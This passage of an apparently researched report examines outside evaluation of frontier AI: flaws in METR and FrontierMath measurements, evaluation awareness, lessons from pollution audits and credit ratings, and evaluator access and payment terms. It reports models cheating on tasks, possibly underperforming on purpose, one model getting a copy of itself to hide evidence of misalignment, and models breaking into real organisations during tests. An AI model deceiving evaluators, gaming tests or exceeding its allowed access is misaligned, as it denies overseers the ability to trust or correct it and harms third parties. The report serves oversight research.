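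That is still just inside METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6, which runs from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). METR had made a mistake, but anyone who quoted the interval along with the estimate was not overconfident. Many people quoted only the estimate. In January, one of the main researchers behind the measure complained that readers overstate its precision and mistake it for the length of time an AI can work independently (METR, 2026).

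The intervals are wide partly because METR has few tasks at the lengths that matter most. *How to game the METR plot*, a LessWrong post, points out that in 2025 the best models had time horizons of one to four hours, a range in which METR had only 14 tasks. The topics of those tasks were public, so a developer could have raised a model's score, perhaps unintentionally, by training it on similar problems. METR then enlarged its task set by about a third, but the best models soon passed most of the new tasks too.

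In November 2026, METR published results from harder tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities also "are getting harder to measure". *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of a report by MIT Technology Review, describes two kinds of added tasks. Some would take people far longer than the original tasks, and others require judgement. In one of the judgement tasks, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful.

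The new tasks can measure more capable models, but they add other sources of error. Timing people on very long tasks is expensive, so METR has to estimate more of these times, and it already finds such estimates unreliable. Tasks that require judgement usually need human graders, who may disagree.

Epoch AI's errors in FrontierMath were more basic, because they were in the problems themselves. If a benchmark's official answer is wrong, a correct solution is marked as a failure. If every error had this effect, a perfect model could have scored only 58% before the 2026 correction, though some of the errors may have been less serious. The two disputed scores for OpenAI's o3 both predate the correction, so they came from the flawed problems.

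### How a test gives false reassurance

Most of the known weaknesses in METR's analysis make the best models look more capable than they are. The opposite error, making a dangerous model look safe, can do more damage. It happens mainly because of weak elicitation, evaluation awareness and test conditions that differ from real use.

Weak elicitation leads evaluators to underestimate what a model can do. When a model fails a task, the evaluator can conclude that it lacks the ability only if it had the tools, instructions and computing power that a capable user would give it. In its May 2026 guidance for evaluators, OpenAI cites AISI's tests of hacking on simulated networks. When AISI raised the token limit from 10 million to 100 million, performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the highest limit. OpenAI recommends that evaluators describe such a result as a lower bound on what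 the model can do.

The guidance also suggests reporting the expected cost of a success. If an attack costs $200 per attempt and works one time in 25, an attacker who keeps trying will spend $5,000 on average to succeed. The 4% success rate alone makes the attack sound harmless.

A shared harness helps evaluators compare models fairly but may not reveal the most that a model can do, as the dispute over ARC-AGI-3 showed. METR uses a small, fixed set of harnesses, so its time horizons may understate what a model could do with a harness built for it. OpenAI asks evaluators to run at least one baseline in Codex, its own coding tool. This would make evaluators less likely to underestimate a model's abilities, though OpenAI also benefits when they show its models at their best.

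Evaluation awareness can mislead an evaluator even when elicitation is good, because a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than it will in use. GPT-5.5 passed Apollo Research's test for deliberate underperformance, but it often suspected that it was in an alignment test. Apollo had given the model a reason to do badly by suggesting that high scores might lead its developer to remove some of its abilities or block its release. None of the samples in the control condition showed this suspicion, so the incentive had probably revealed the test. Apollo therefore couldn't tell whether the model would never underperform or had done well because it recognised the test.

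According to its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), METR instead used AI to review GPT-5's reasoning, which helped it conclude that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. This method works only as long as models reveal their intentions in their reasoning.

Evaluators could mistake a model that hides its misbehaviour for one that behaves better. In its June report, METR was somewhat reassured that Sol's bad behaviour was so obvious, because this suggested that OpenAI would also detect something worse. METR said it might worry more about a later model that misbehaved much less, since that model might have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI had already told METR of incidents in which Sol tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. METR's warning applies to improvements like Astra's on OpenAI's own tests of misbehaviour. METR also wrote that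 an ordinary test before release can't show whether a model's behaviour has improved or the model has just become better at hiding, because finding out requires deep access to the developer's systems.

Finally, a test may leave out something that matters in use. An evaluator who studies one agent at a time learns little about what 1,200 agents will do together, as the attack on Hugging Face showed. This can happen even if the model doesn't recognise the test, and stronger elicitation of a single agent won't fix it.

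The same mismatch can make a model look more useful than it is. METR's tasks are scored automatically and involve no other agents, and few of them penalize mistakes. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin cites these limits from METR's own paper and argues that the results are almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers. That goes too far, because AISI found a similar trend with its own tasks, but tests do differ greatly from real work. When METR gave an agent a few real tasks from its 2025 productivity trial, the agent's code often passed every automatic test but very rarely passed human review.

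In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses company data to estimate that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Benchmark scores imply task lengths 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Part of the gap arises because METR defines task length as the time a generally skilled programmer would need, and an expert in the field might be up to ten times as fast. Adjusting for the full factor of ten would still leave a three- or fourfold gap. Naam also derives his benchmark figures from a rule of thumb that links models' general scores to time horizons, so some of the remaining gap may come from an error in that rule rather than in METR's tests.

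### Matching the claim to the test

A weak test does little harm if nobody bases a strong claim on it. In its guidance, OpenAI asks evaluators to report the claim they are testing, the exact system, the budget, how they elicited the model's abilities and how they checked for distorted results. Suppose a model fails to break into a simulated network. An evaluator could make the strong claim that the model can't attack company networks. An evaluator who followed the guidance might instead report that the model failed in ten attempts with a limit of 10 million tokens, and that it was still making progress when it reached the limit. Readers could then see that the result doesn't rule out success with more computing power.

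Confidence intervals show how uncertain an evaluator's estimates are. Opus 4.6's estimated time horizon was twice that of the previous leader, GPT-5.2, and Lee thinks this did much to create the impression that progress was speeding up. He argues that the interval, 5 to 66 hours, was too wide to tell whether the apparent acceleration was real. An interval can also omit an important source of uncertainty. METR had to publish three estimates for Sol because no single interval included the effect of the scoring rule.

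Evaluators can find errors in a score by reading transcripts, the full records of what a model did in a test. METR first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon at about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that the model had cheated in some of its successful attempts, and the estimate fell to about six hours. Transcripts can also show whether a model failed because it lacked the ability, refused to help, or was missing a file the task required.

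Publishing every transcript, however, would reveal the tasks that evaluators keep private (about 85% of METR's), and developers could then train their models on them. An evaluator can partly solve this by publishing a few examples and letting another organisation read the rest.

### When the test itself does harm

In 2026, badly configured evaluations let AI models reach real companies' systems. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had broken into three organisations during such tests, the earliest in April. In one case, a malicious software package created by Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems. Irregular, the contractor that also tested Astra, ran some of the evaluations that went wrong that year.

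Whoever sets up a hacking test is making the safety claim that the model can't hurt anyone outside the test. That claim was false in these cases, as it was in AISI's July tests and in the OpenAI test that led to the attack on Hugging Face.

These accidents are hard to prevent without making the tests less informative. AISI's simulated internet protected real people during its test of Astra but also made the result harder to interpret. If evaluators give a model real tools and connections, they learn more about how it will behave in use but also run a greater risk of harming someone.

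Realistic tests can also be expensive. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client wanted a harder version of a popular hacking benchmark, with serious, unpublished software flaws. To build it responsibly, he said, EquiStamp would have to buy information about such flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each, in competition with the Russian and North Korean governments. One leading AI company told him that its model could use the open internet to find new flaws. That would be cheaper, but it could lead the model to probe systems whose owners had never agreed to a test.

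### Whether evaluators are better calibrated than developers

To compare the two groups, we would need their forecasts on the same questions, made at the same time, with probabilities attached. No such record seems to exist. METR's assessments of future risk are the closest published forecasts. After testing GPT-5, METR judged it very unlikely that modest further development would bring AI close to automating AI research or spreading out of control, unless the trend broke dramatically. In its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which OpenAI released in late 2025, METR updated this assessment to cover the following six months.

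Those six months have passed, and the forecast was probably right. The closest thing to a contradiction is METR's later finding that agents inside AI companies could plausibly start a small rogue deployment, which is a lesser danger. But the forecast was easy to get right, because METR said "very unlikely" without giving a number and excluded the possibility of a break in the trend, the case in which a warning would have mattered most.

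Outsiders have also made predictions that were easier to check, and several underestimated AI. These include AISI's forecasts about hacking, most of the experts' predictions about engineering in Kirgis and colleagues' experiment, and, according to Zvi, METR staff's expectations about acceleration at Anthropic. The experts who forecast the result of METR's 2025 productivity trial overestimated AI.

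In the two cases where a developer's view is available, the developer was closer to the eventual result. Anthropic's private estimate of its own acceleration almost matched METR's later figure, and OpenAI rated Astra's hacking ability at the highest level in its safety rules before AISI published its results. This is weak evidence that developers are better calibrated in general, because they had seen their unreleased models, while most outsiders were guessing from older ones. People are also more likely to write about an evaluator's surprise than about a forecast that came true.

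METR could start building a better record of its accuracy with data it already has. If its 95% confidence intervals are sound, about 95% of them should contain the true time horizons. When METR retests an older model on a larger set of tasks, it can check whether the new estimate falls within the old interval. That is more likely if the two sets share many tasks, as METR's did in January, but frequent misses would still show that the intervals were too narrow. METR could also publish a predicted time horizon for each new model before testing it and invite the developer to do the same.

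## What happened when other industries used outside auditors?

Nobody has run a controlled trial of outside evaluation in AI. The best evidence from another industry comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where researchers changed who chose, paid and checked the auditors of polluting factories. False reports of compliance fell by about 80%, and the factories polluted less. The evidence on credit ratings is less encouraging. Agencies favour the companies that pay them, but ratings paid for by investors are not clearly better, and competition between agencies may have made ratings worse.

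### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Gujarat introduced outside audits for highly polluting plants in 1996 because government inspections seemed to be failing to enforce pollution limits. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year, measured the pollution in its wastewater and smoke, and reported to the state regulator.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues report in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) that regulators, auditors and plants all agreed that the pollution audits were unreliable, even though the rules looked strict. An audit team could take on at most 15 plants a year, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could withdraw the certificate of a firm that filed false reports. A proper audit of a textile plant cost roughly 40,000 rupees, but a plant could buy a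 report for as little as 10,000 (then about $200), so some auditors probably skipped measurements.

The researchers worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment that covered 473 plants, most of them textile factories. They randomly chose 233 plants for a new audit system and left the other 240 under the old one. Under the new system, they randomly assigned each plant an auditor and paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work, from a central fund. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the researchers tied pay to accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings came closest to the engineers' readings earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

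Near the end of the second year, the engineers also visited a sample of plants under the old system, where the auditors did not expect these visits. The engineers found that 56% of pollution readings were within the legal limits. The auditors had reported a share about 29 percentage points higher.

Many auditors seem to have invented readings that would not attract attention. They reported most plants at between 75% and 100% of the legal limit for fine particles in smoke. Back-checks of the same plants found few readings in that range.

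| Particle readings just below the limit | Auditors' reports | Back-checks |
|---|---|---|
| Plants under the old system | 73% | 19% |
| Plants under the new system | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, the new system cut the exaggeration of compliance from 29 percentage points to about 5, though the particle readings show that some false reporting continued. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they were 18 percentage points less likely to report that a reading was within the limit under the new one. The improvement therefore can't be due only to better auditors joining the new scheme.

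Plants under the new system also cut their pollution. About six months after the last audits, it averaged 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the other plants (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution. The size of the effect is uncertain, partly because a few plants under the old system had extremely high readings. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings, the estimate fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

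The share of readings within the limits hardly changed, because only the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from an honest report, cut their pollution. The regulator threatened to close the plant or cut off its electricity more than 70% of the time when its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, but less than 10% of the time for readings up to one and a half times the limit.

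### Which part of the reform worked

Plants under the new system got randomly assigned auditors, central payment and back-checks all together, so comparing them with the other plants can't show how much each reform contributed. Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test the reforms separately.

The researchers have some evidence on pay for accuracy, because this pay began a year after the other changes. When it began, the pollution levels that auditors reported under the new system jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the old one, after falling throughout the first year. But the researchers did not randomise the timing, so something else that changed between the two years could explain the jump. Back-checks may also have helped, since auditors at plants under the old system reported more accurately if an engineer had recently checked one of their plants.

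Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts of the reform depend on each other. An auditor who gets a higher fee but faces no checks can keep the money without doing the work. If plants still choose their auditors, back-checks are a weak deterrent because a reputation for leniency still attracts clients. Random assignment does little good if the fee doesn't cover the measurements. This economic reasoning is plausible, but the experiment didn't establish it.

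AI policies modeled on Gujarat's reform may copy only part of it. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that developers pay into a common fund, which would choose and pay the evaluators. It suggests a contribution of 0.05% of each company's capital spending on general-purpose AI, or about $10 million to $50 million. The fund resembles Gujarat's central pool, but the plan says little about repeating evaluators' measurements and doesn't tie their pay to accuracy, so the Gujarat experiment only partly supports it.

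The experiment also did not measure overconfidence, because Duflo and colleagues recorded what auditors reported and what plants emitted, not what anyone believed. The regulator already thought the audits were useless for enforcement and gave most of them only a cursory look, so the false reports had probably not made it overconfident. Plant operators may have known they were breaking the law. Better incentives can stop auditors from lying, but they may not correct a developer that sincerely overrates its safeguards, because an honest evaluator may make the same mistake.

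### Who pays for credit ratings

A credit rating is an agency's judgement of how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. Credit ratings resemble AI safety claims more closely than pollution readings do, because both ratings and safety claims concern future events that are usually rare. The borrower generally pays for the rating and wants it to be high.

Investors used to pay for bond ratings. Moody's began charging issuers in 1970, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) followed in 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) used this gap to study whether ratings depend on who pays. For bonds issued from 1971 until S&P's switch, Moody's ratings were higher than S&P's for the same bonds. After S&P switched, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. They rose only for bonds whose issuers probably paid higher fees or had more to gain from a good rating.

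The average rise was about 20% of a rating category. This was small, but it cut the interest on the bonds by roughly 0.1 percentage points, saving an issuer about $51,000 a year in 1974.

Bonsall (2014), in *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties*, studied the same switch to issuer payment and found that agencies paid by issuers became better at predicting default, relative to agencies paid by investors. His explanation is that a contract between the agency and the issuer should improve the flow of private information. If so, some of the rise in ratings that Jiang and colleagues attribute to a conflict of interest may have come from agencies learning good news about issuers.

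The conflict is easier to see in loans whose interest rate rises when the borrower's credit rating falls. In 2005 Disney arranged a $2.25 billion loan facility on these terms. A downgrade from A+ to A would have cost it nothing, but a further downgrade to A− could have cost up to $225,000 a year. In *Who Prices Credit Rating Inflation?*, Herpfer and Maturana (2025) used such differences to test whether agencies hesitate to downgrade a client when doing so is expensive for the client.

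Credit rating agencies were less likely to downgrade a borrower when the downgrade would cost the borrower more. When that cost was one standard deviation higher, the chance of a downgrade in any quarter was 26% lower than average. The effect was stronger for the agencies' most profitable clients. It held within individual loans over time, so it can't be explained just by safer companies choosing loans that make downgrades more costly. It also appeared after a collapse in commodity prices, when everyone could see that the affected companies were in trouble, which suggests that the agencies weren't simply missing bad news that borrowers had hidden.

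Punishment doesn't seem to have made rating agencies stricter. After the financial crisis, S&P and Moody's reached large settlements with the US government over inflated ratings of mortgage-related securities, and renewed their commitment to impartial ratings. Herpfer and Maturana found no sign that the agencies became more willing to impose costly downgrades afterwards, at least in this loan market.

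Banks did not fully trust the ratings. They charged more interest on loans where the rating agency had a larger conflict of interest, but they were also more likely to sell those loans, and to sell them sooner. The investors who bought the loans demanded much less compensation for the conflict than the banks did. A biased AI evaluation could similarly mislead officials or customers even if specialists know how far to discount it.

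### When someone else pays

Rating agencies that charge investors have conflicts of interest too. Insurers have to hold more capital against bonds with worse ratings, so an insurer may want a generous rating for a bond that pays high interest. Oxford Law Blogs' *Conflict of Interest in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (2022) describes a study of Egan-Jones, an investor-paid agency whose ratings count under American insurance rules. The study found that Egan-Jones gave more favourable ratings to bonds with higher yields, especially the kinds of bonds that insurers usually buy.

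Qin and Zhou (2025), in *Are investor‐paid credit ratings superior?*, compared Egan-Jones, which investors pay, with three agencies that issuers pay. They found that neither method of payment produced stricter or more accurate ratings. S&P's ratings were stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones's, while Fitch's were less strict and had similar or lower accuracy. Differences between agencies seem to matter at least as much as who pays them.

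A rating agency that investors pay can be a useful check on agencies that issuers pay, such as S&P. *Can investor-paid credit rating agencies improve the information quality* (Xia, 2014) found that S&P's ratings of a company responded more to its credit risk after Egan-Jones, which investors pay, began to rate the company too. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Managerial Information Disclosure* found that managers also volunteered more bad news once Egan-Jones covered their company, particularly where other agencies tended to inflate ratings. Neither study assigned Egan-Jones to companies at random, so other changes at those companies may explain part of the results. But the results suggest that an evaluator can improve a developer's claims without publishing a correction, because the developer knows that someone with different interests is looking.

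Medicine has a similar payment problem. A 2017 Cochrane review found that drug and medical device studies sponsored by manufacturers were about a third more likely to reach favourable conclusions than studies that were not. Standard checks for bias in the studies' methods did not explain the difference. A reviewer of an AI developer's safety report may likewise find nothing wrong with the methods, even if the developer chose questions that suit it.

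### More agencies, worse ratings

More competition is an obvious remedy if three agencies dominate a market and all are paid by the companies they rate. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) studies what happened when Fitch became a serious rival to Moody's and S&P. In the median industry, Fitch issued fewer than one in ten corporate bond ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007. Fitch grew faster in some industries than in others, so Becker and Milbourn could compare how the quality of Moody's and S&P's ratings changed across industries.

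Where Fitch gained market share, the ratings became more generous and less informative about the market value of bonds. S&P's ratings also became worse at predicting default. Where Fitch had a small share, companies that S&P rated as speculative were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it rated as investment grade. Where Fitch had a large share, they were only 2.2 times as likely.

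Becker and Milbourn suggest this may be because competition makes a good reputation less valuable. An agency that expects to keep its clients for decades has more reason to protect its reputation, even if that means annoying one of them, than an agency that is likely to lose them to rivals. Reputation matters a great deal in this market because defaults are infrequent and may come years after a rating, so nobody can quickly tell whether the rating was good.

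Fitch didn't enter industries at random, and it may have grown where default was already becoming hard to predict. Becker and Milbourn checked this by predicting default from companies' accounts, and found that the predictions were no worse in industries where Fitch was strong. They also got similar results when they replaced Fitch's actual market share with a forecast based only on its position in 1995. *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Bae, Kang and Wang, 2015) re-examined the effect of Fitch's market share, and the American evidence as a whole remains ambiguous.

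Becker and Milbourn found that S&P's ratings deteriorated when Fitch arrived as a competitor, while Xia found that they improved when Egan-Jones did. The results may differ because Fitch competed with S&P for the same paying clients, whereas investors paid Egan-Jones. If both results are right, adding evaluators may help when they don't depend on developers for business, and may do harm when developers can hire whichever evaluator is most agreeable.

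### How much carries over to AI

The three fields differ most in how soon, if ever, anyone can tell whether the outsider was right.

| | Pollution audits in Gujarat | Corporate credit ratings | Evaluations of frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the outsider judges | The amount of pollution | The chance of default | What a model can do, and the chance of catastrophe |
| When the truth is known | Within weeks | Over years, across many borrowers | Quickly for a benchmark score, perhaps never for catastrophe |
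| Outside organisations | 42 in the first year, then 34 | Three dominant agencies | A few dozen |
| Who can act on a bad result | A regulator that can close plants | Lenders, investors and financial regulators | Mostly the developer |

Back-checks suit AI claims that someone can measure again. A second evaluator can rerun a random sample of another's benchmark tests or try to break a safeguard that another has approved. Two runs will differ somewhat by chance, as two samples of wastewater do. Capability claims can also be compared with outcomes once those are known, just as the final bill for a bridge or warship shows whether an independent cost estimate was closer than the original.

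If Gujarat's pay for accuracy worked, it was because the engineers' readings were close to the truth. A claim that catastrophic risk is low can't be checked by repeating a measurement, so a second reviewer can only judge the same argument again. A fund that paid reviewers according to how closely they agreed with a second opinion would reward them for guessing that opinion, and two reviewers with the same blind spot would both earn the bonus.

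Planted errors would be a better basis for such payments, because whoever planted them would know the right answer. Duflo and colleagues mention a similar theoretical proposal, in which the person who hires an inspector secretly changes something at random and checks whether the inspector reports it. But an evaluator who finds every planted error might still miss kinds of errors nobody thought to plant.

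Random assignment is harder in AI because there are so few evaluators. In Gujarat, dozens of firms could do the same routine measurements. An AI evaluator that specialises in biology can't easily take over a study of whether models conceal their goals, so there might be only two or three qualified evaluators to choose from. They would also keep evaluating the same developers. An evaluator that criticises a company this year may need that company's permission for a research project next year, or have staff who hope to work there. Paying evaluators centrally doesn't remove those reasons to be lenient.

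Reassigning auditors often would also waste what they had learned. METR needed eleven weeks at Anthropic to reach a conclusion it still considered uncertain, and a new team would have to learn much of the same material. Duflo and colleagues expect this problem in any complex field where auditors have to learn a client's business, and suggest assignments of more than a year in such fields.

Simply creating more evaluators may be a mistake, even though they are in short supply. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) call for the number of auditors to grow quickly without a loss of quality, though some of them work for organisations that could gain from this growth. They also want standard terms that stop developers from shopping for a lenient auditor, and a separate body to oversee the auditors. Becker and Milbourn's findings are a reason to put those protections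 in place before the market grows, and the credit agencies' record after their settlements suggests that promises of better behaviour are unreliable.

Independence could also leave evaluators with less information. A pollution auditor needs little from a plant beyond access to its outlets and chimneys, but METR relied on Anthropic's own researchers to collect and interpret data. If Bonsall is right that paying clients tell their credit rating agencies more, cutting the ties between developers and evaluators might make the evaluators less biased but also less well informed. A legal right of access would reduce this problem, though it can't force a company's staff to be helpful.

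Back-checks are harder for AI models than for Gujarat's factories because models change faster. The typical back-check in Gujarat came ten days after the audit, and a factory usually runs in much the same way ten days later. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit of an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks. A back-check therefore needs an exact copy of the version the first evaluator tested. If the results differ, the evaluators can then rule out a change to the model and look for a mistake. Even if the results agree, they may be weak evidence about the version now in use.

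Although the law in Gujarat required audits, between 26% and 36% of the plants filed none, depending on the year and the group. Some had closed or said they were exempt, but Duflo and colleagues found signs that, under the old system, especially dirty plants were avoiding the audits. An AI developer with a worrying model would have the same reason to claim an exemption, such as one of those in the EU's code of practice.

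Finally, the plants cleaned up because the regulator was willing to punish them. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off water or electricity to about one plant in ten. Few governments have comparable powers over AI developers, and none has used them so routinely. Without such powers, even an evaluator as honest as the best auditors in Gujarat could still have to rely on the developer's goodwill, or its fear of bad publicity, for anything to change.

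## What access, payment and publication terms make evaluation work?

Access to internal evidence is the condition with the best support from AI cases, because METR corrected some of Anthropic's claims only after learning things the company had not published. The evidence that payment and selection matter comes mostly from other industries. The case for protecting employees who talk to evaluators rests on argument and on a dispute at OpenAI that outsiders can't settle. Developers and evaluators still set most of these terms in private contracts, and a developer can agree to different terms with each evaluator.

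### How much an auditor takes on trust

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which tell readers how much confidence an audit can support.

| Level | What the auditors rely on | What they can speak to | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Largely information the company provides | Mainly the properties of a particular system | The best existing practice, and the proposed baseline for frontier AI |
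| AAL-2 | More non-public information, and less of the company's word | Risks across the company as well as in one system | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Fewer untested assumptions | The full range of relevant systems, processes and risks | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Evidence strong enough to expose deception | The same, with significant deception by the company ruled out | Not yet feasible |

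The levels grade the audit rather than the company, so an AAL-2 audit could conclude that a developer's safeguards are poor.

At higher levels, the auditor depends less on the developer's honesty. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a developer has hidden a fact that would overturn one of its claims. An auditor who works only from material the developer supplies can't be more than about 95% sure of that claim, however good the audit is otherwise. More documents of the same kind won't raise that limit, but records that the developer didn't prepare for the auditor might.

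METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic look closer to AAL-2 than to AAL-1, since METR saw internal records and studied the pace of research across the company. But it still relied partly on Anthropic's staff and on what the company was willing to show it. Under those conditions, METR could probably have caught a careless mistake, but it might have missed deliberate deception if the company had planned it well.

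A grading scale could also create overconfidence, because a customer who reads that a developer has passed an AAL-2 audit may mistake the level for a safety rating. The scale's co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so evaluators helped to write a standard that favours the deep access they want. They are right, though, that auditors can check more when they have more access.

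### What deeper access buys

METR has reviewed Anthropic's claims about automated research twice, with much more access the second time. In May 2026, it could show that Anthropic's evidence was weak. In November, internal data allowed it to make its own estimate and reveal the company's private doubts. Access doesn't explain the whole difference, because the question had changed slightly between the reviews and the models had improved.

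In the autumn, a public argument began over how much access evaluators need. Anthropic pledged to give embedded evaluators employee-level access, and on September 12th OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" too. Six METR employees now work inside Anthropic. On November 16th OpenAI announced its own agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models.

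OpenAI will give Apollo much more access than outsiders normally get. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, Apollo will receive relevant code and datasets, along with training run results that include the model's available reasoning and rewards, and can question versions of the model saved during training. This should help address Apollo's complaint that tests just before release come too late. But the access covers only agreed claims, particular models and set periods.

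Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states plainly that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce can ask for more as it works, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. METR had proposed in October that outsiders who experiment on unreleased models should ideally have the same code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. In a footnote, OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assessment would be "less expansive" than the proposal, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). (The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, which OpenAI contests.)

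Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that none of the four has access to OpenAI's internal Slack. Documents written for an evaluator contain what someone at the company thought relevant, so an evaluator who can't read employees' ordinary messages may miss a worry that nobody thought to pass on.

OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo if sharing it is technically infeasible, poses security risks or would compromise intellectual property. Each can be a good reason. Training methods are among a developer's most valuable secrets, and an evaluator who works for several competitors could leak them by accident. Every additional person with access to unreleased models also gives thieves another target. A detailed account of how to defeat a safeguard helps anyone who wants to defeat it.

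Brundage and colleagues reply that companies already show sensitive information to financial auditors, potential buyers and hired hackers under strict terms. A developer could let a few members of the audit team read its most sensitive material on site, under a restrictive non-disclosure agreement. They also suggest letting AI summarise or analyse material that is too sensitive to share.

The second suggestion has a serious weakness, because an evaluator who is allowed to see only an AI-written summary can't catch its errors by checking it against the original. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack, wrote that the AI agents his team used for analysis often missed key details, were wrong or overconfident, or were very hard to understand. The AI that writes the summary may well also be the developer's own.

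The replies answer the objection to showing secrets to an evaluator better than they answer the objection to publishing them. A developer that trusts METR with a training record may still reasonably object to its competitors reading it. But keeping a record from the public is no reason to withhold it entirely from the evaluator.

### Time and staff

Outsiders may get little time to investigate even a serious incident, as the Hugging Face investigation shows. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI first gave the team two days on site, then invited it back twice, for a total of six days. If all three investigators had spent six eight-hour days only reading the agents' 70,000 messages and files, they would have had about seven seconds for each. They handed much of the analysis to AI agents, which they acknowledged have much worse judgement than human researchers.

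The new arrangements are longer. Apollo's team will spend 24 person-months at OpenAI if all six members work there full time, compared with a little over six for METR's assessment of Anthropic. Transluce's first pilot, which starts in early December, will last only six weeks, but Transluce expects to do a fuller assessment in early 2027.

An evaluation requires the developer's own safety researchers to answer questions and prepare data, and it may delay a release. A long study may also describe a model that the developer has already replaced. Brundage and colleagues propose attaching explicit assumptions to each finding and automatically withdrawing the finding when an assumption fails. They would keep slow, deep reviews for things that change slowly, such as how a company makes safety decisions, and use automated monitoring for things that change daily.

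Evaluators who share an office with their hosts for months may come to see problems the way their hosts do, so more time does not always make an evaluator more independent. This is one argument for limiting consecutive audits, as Gujarat did even before its reforms.

The shortage of evaluators may be harder to fix than the shortage of time for evaluations. METR now has staff inside Anthropic, has agreed to assess OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and earlier in 2026 examined internal models at four companies. If METR has a blind spot, it will affect the checks on several leading developers. Spreading the work among other organisations would reduce that risk, but would mean relying on people who have never done this kind of assessment.

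### Who pays

METR takes no fee for its evaluations but accepts model access and tokens from developers. Transluce has similar terms for its pilot with OpenAI. Neither Transluce nor its staff will take payment, but OpenAI will cover computing costs and provide devices, infrastructure and desks. Other evaluators, such as the contractor Irregular, work for pay.

An evaluator can have a business interest in a developer even without being paid for an evaluation, as Goodfire's case shows. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. OpenAI says the primary audience for Goodfire's findings is its own researchers, who will use them to improve safety. Mowshowitz says this looks a lot like contract work. Such work may well make models safer, but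 it is closer to giving the developer expert help than to checking its claims.

An evaluator that refuses fees still has a reason to be lenient if it depends on companies' goodwill. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR writes that it relies on strong working relationships with companies, and that this affected the assessment's design and made it less inclined to contest redactions. METR also avoided inviting comparisons between companies and left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. It made these choices about companies whose permission it would need again, although most careful writers would cut a weak claim anyway, and METR stands by its conclusions.

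This suggests that changing who pays would solve only part of the problem. If a pooled fund like the one Koivula and Tlaie propose paid METR's salaries, developers could still give the next evaluation to someone else or shorten METR's access. The fund would help more if it also chose the evaluator and developers had to admit whoever it chose, as in Gujarat's system. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on alternatives to payment by the developer, but don't choose one. In the meantime, they call for waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors, and for disclosure of financial ties.

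OpenAI's protocols for its embedded assessors include conflict disclosures and a waiting period. These measures, like Anthropic's rule against holding its equity, are easy to adopt. However, a waiting period shrinks an already small field, because some specialists will not accept a job that prevents them from taking the next one.

State funding gives evaluators a source of money other than the developers. AISI and CAISI can use it to pay for tests that no customer would order. But a government may have its own reasons to want a particular result, as the Department of Commerce does when CAISI compares American models with Chinese ones. Government teams also still need to stay on good terms with developers, because they depend on them for early access unless a law provides it.

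### Who sets the questions

An evaluator that is free to report anything it finds may still not be allowed to look where the problem is. The table compares four arrangements by their rules on what evaluators can investigate, access and publish.

| Term | METR at four companies, February to March 2026 | METR at Anthropic, August to October 2026 | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
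| Access | The best internal models, their raw reasoning, and private information on their use | Internal data and documents, scores of unreleased models, about fifteen interviews | Selected models, training records and code, and approved staff | A handful of models, at least one of them internal, and selected tests, transcripts and safety documents |
| Duration | One month | Eleven weeks | Four months | Six weeks |
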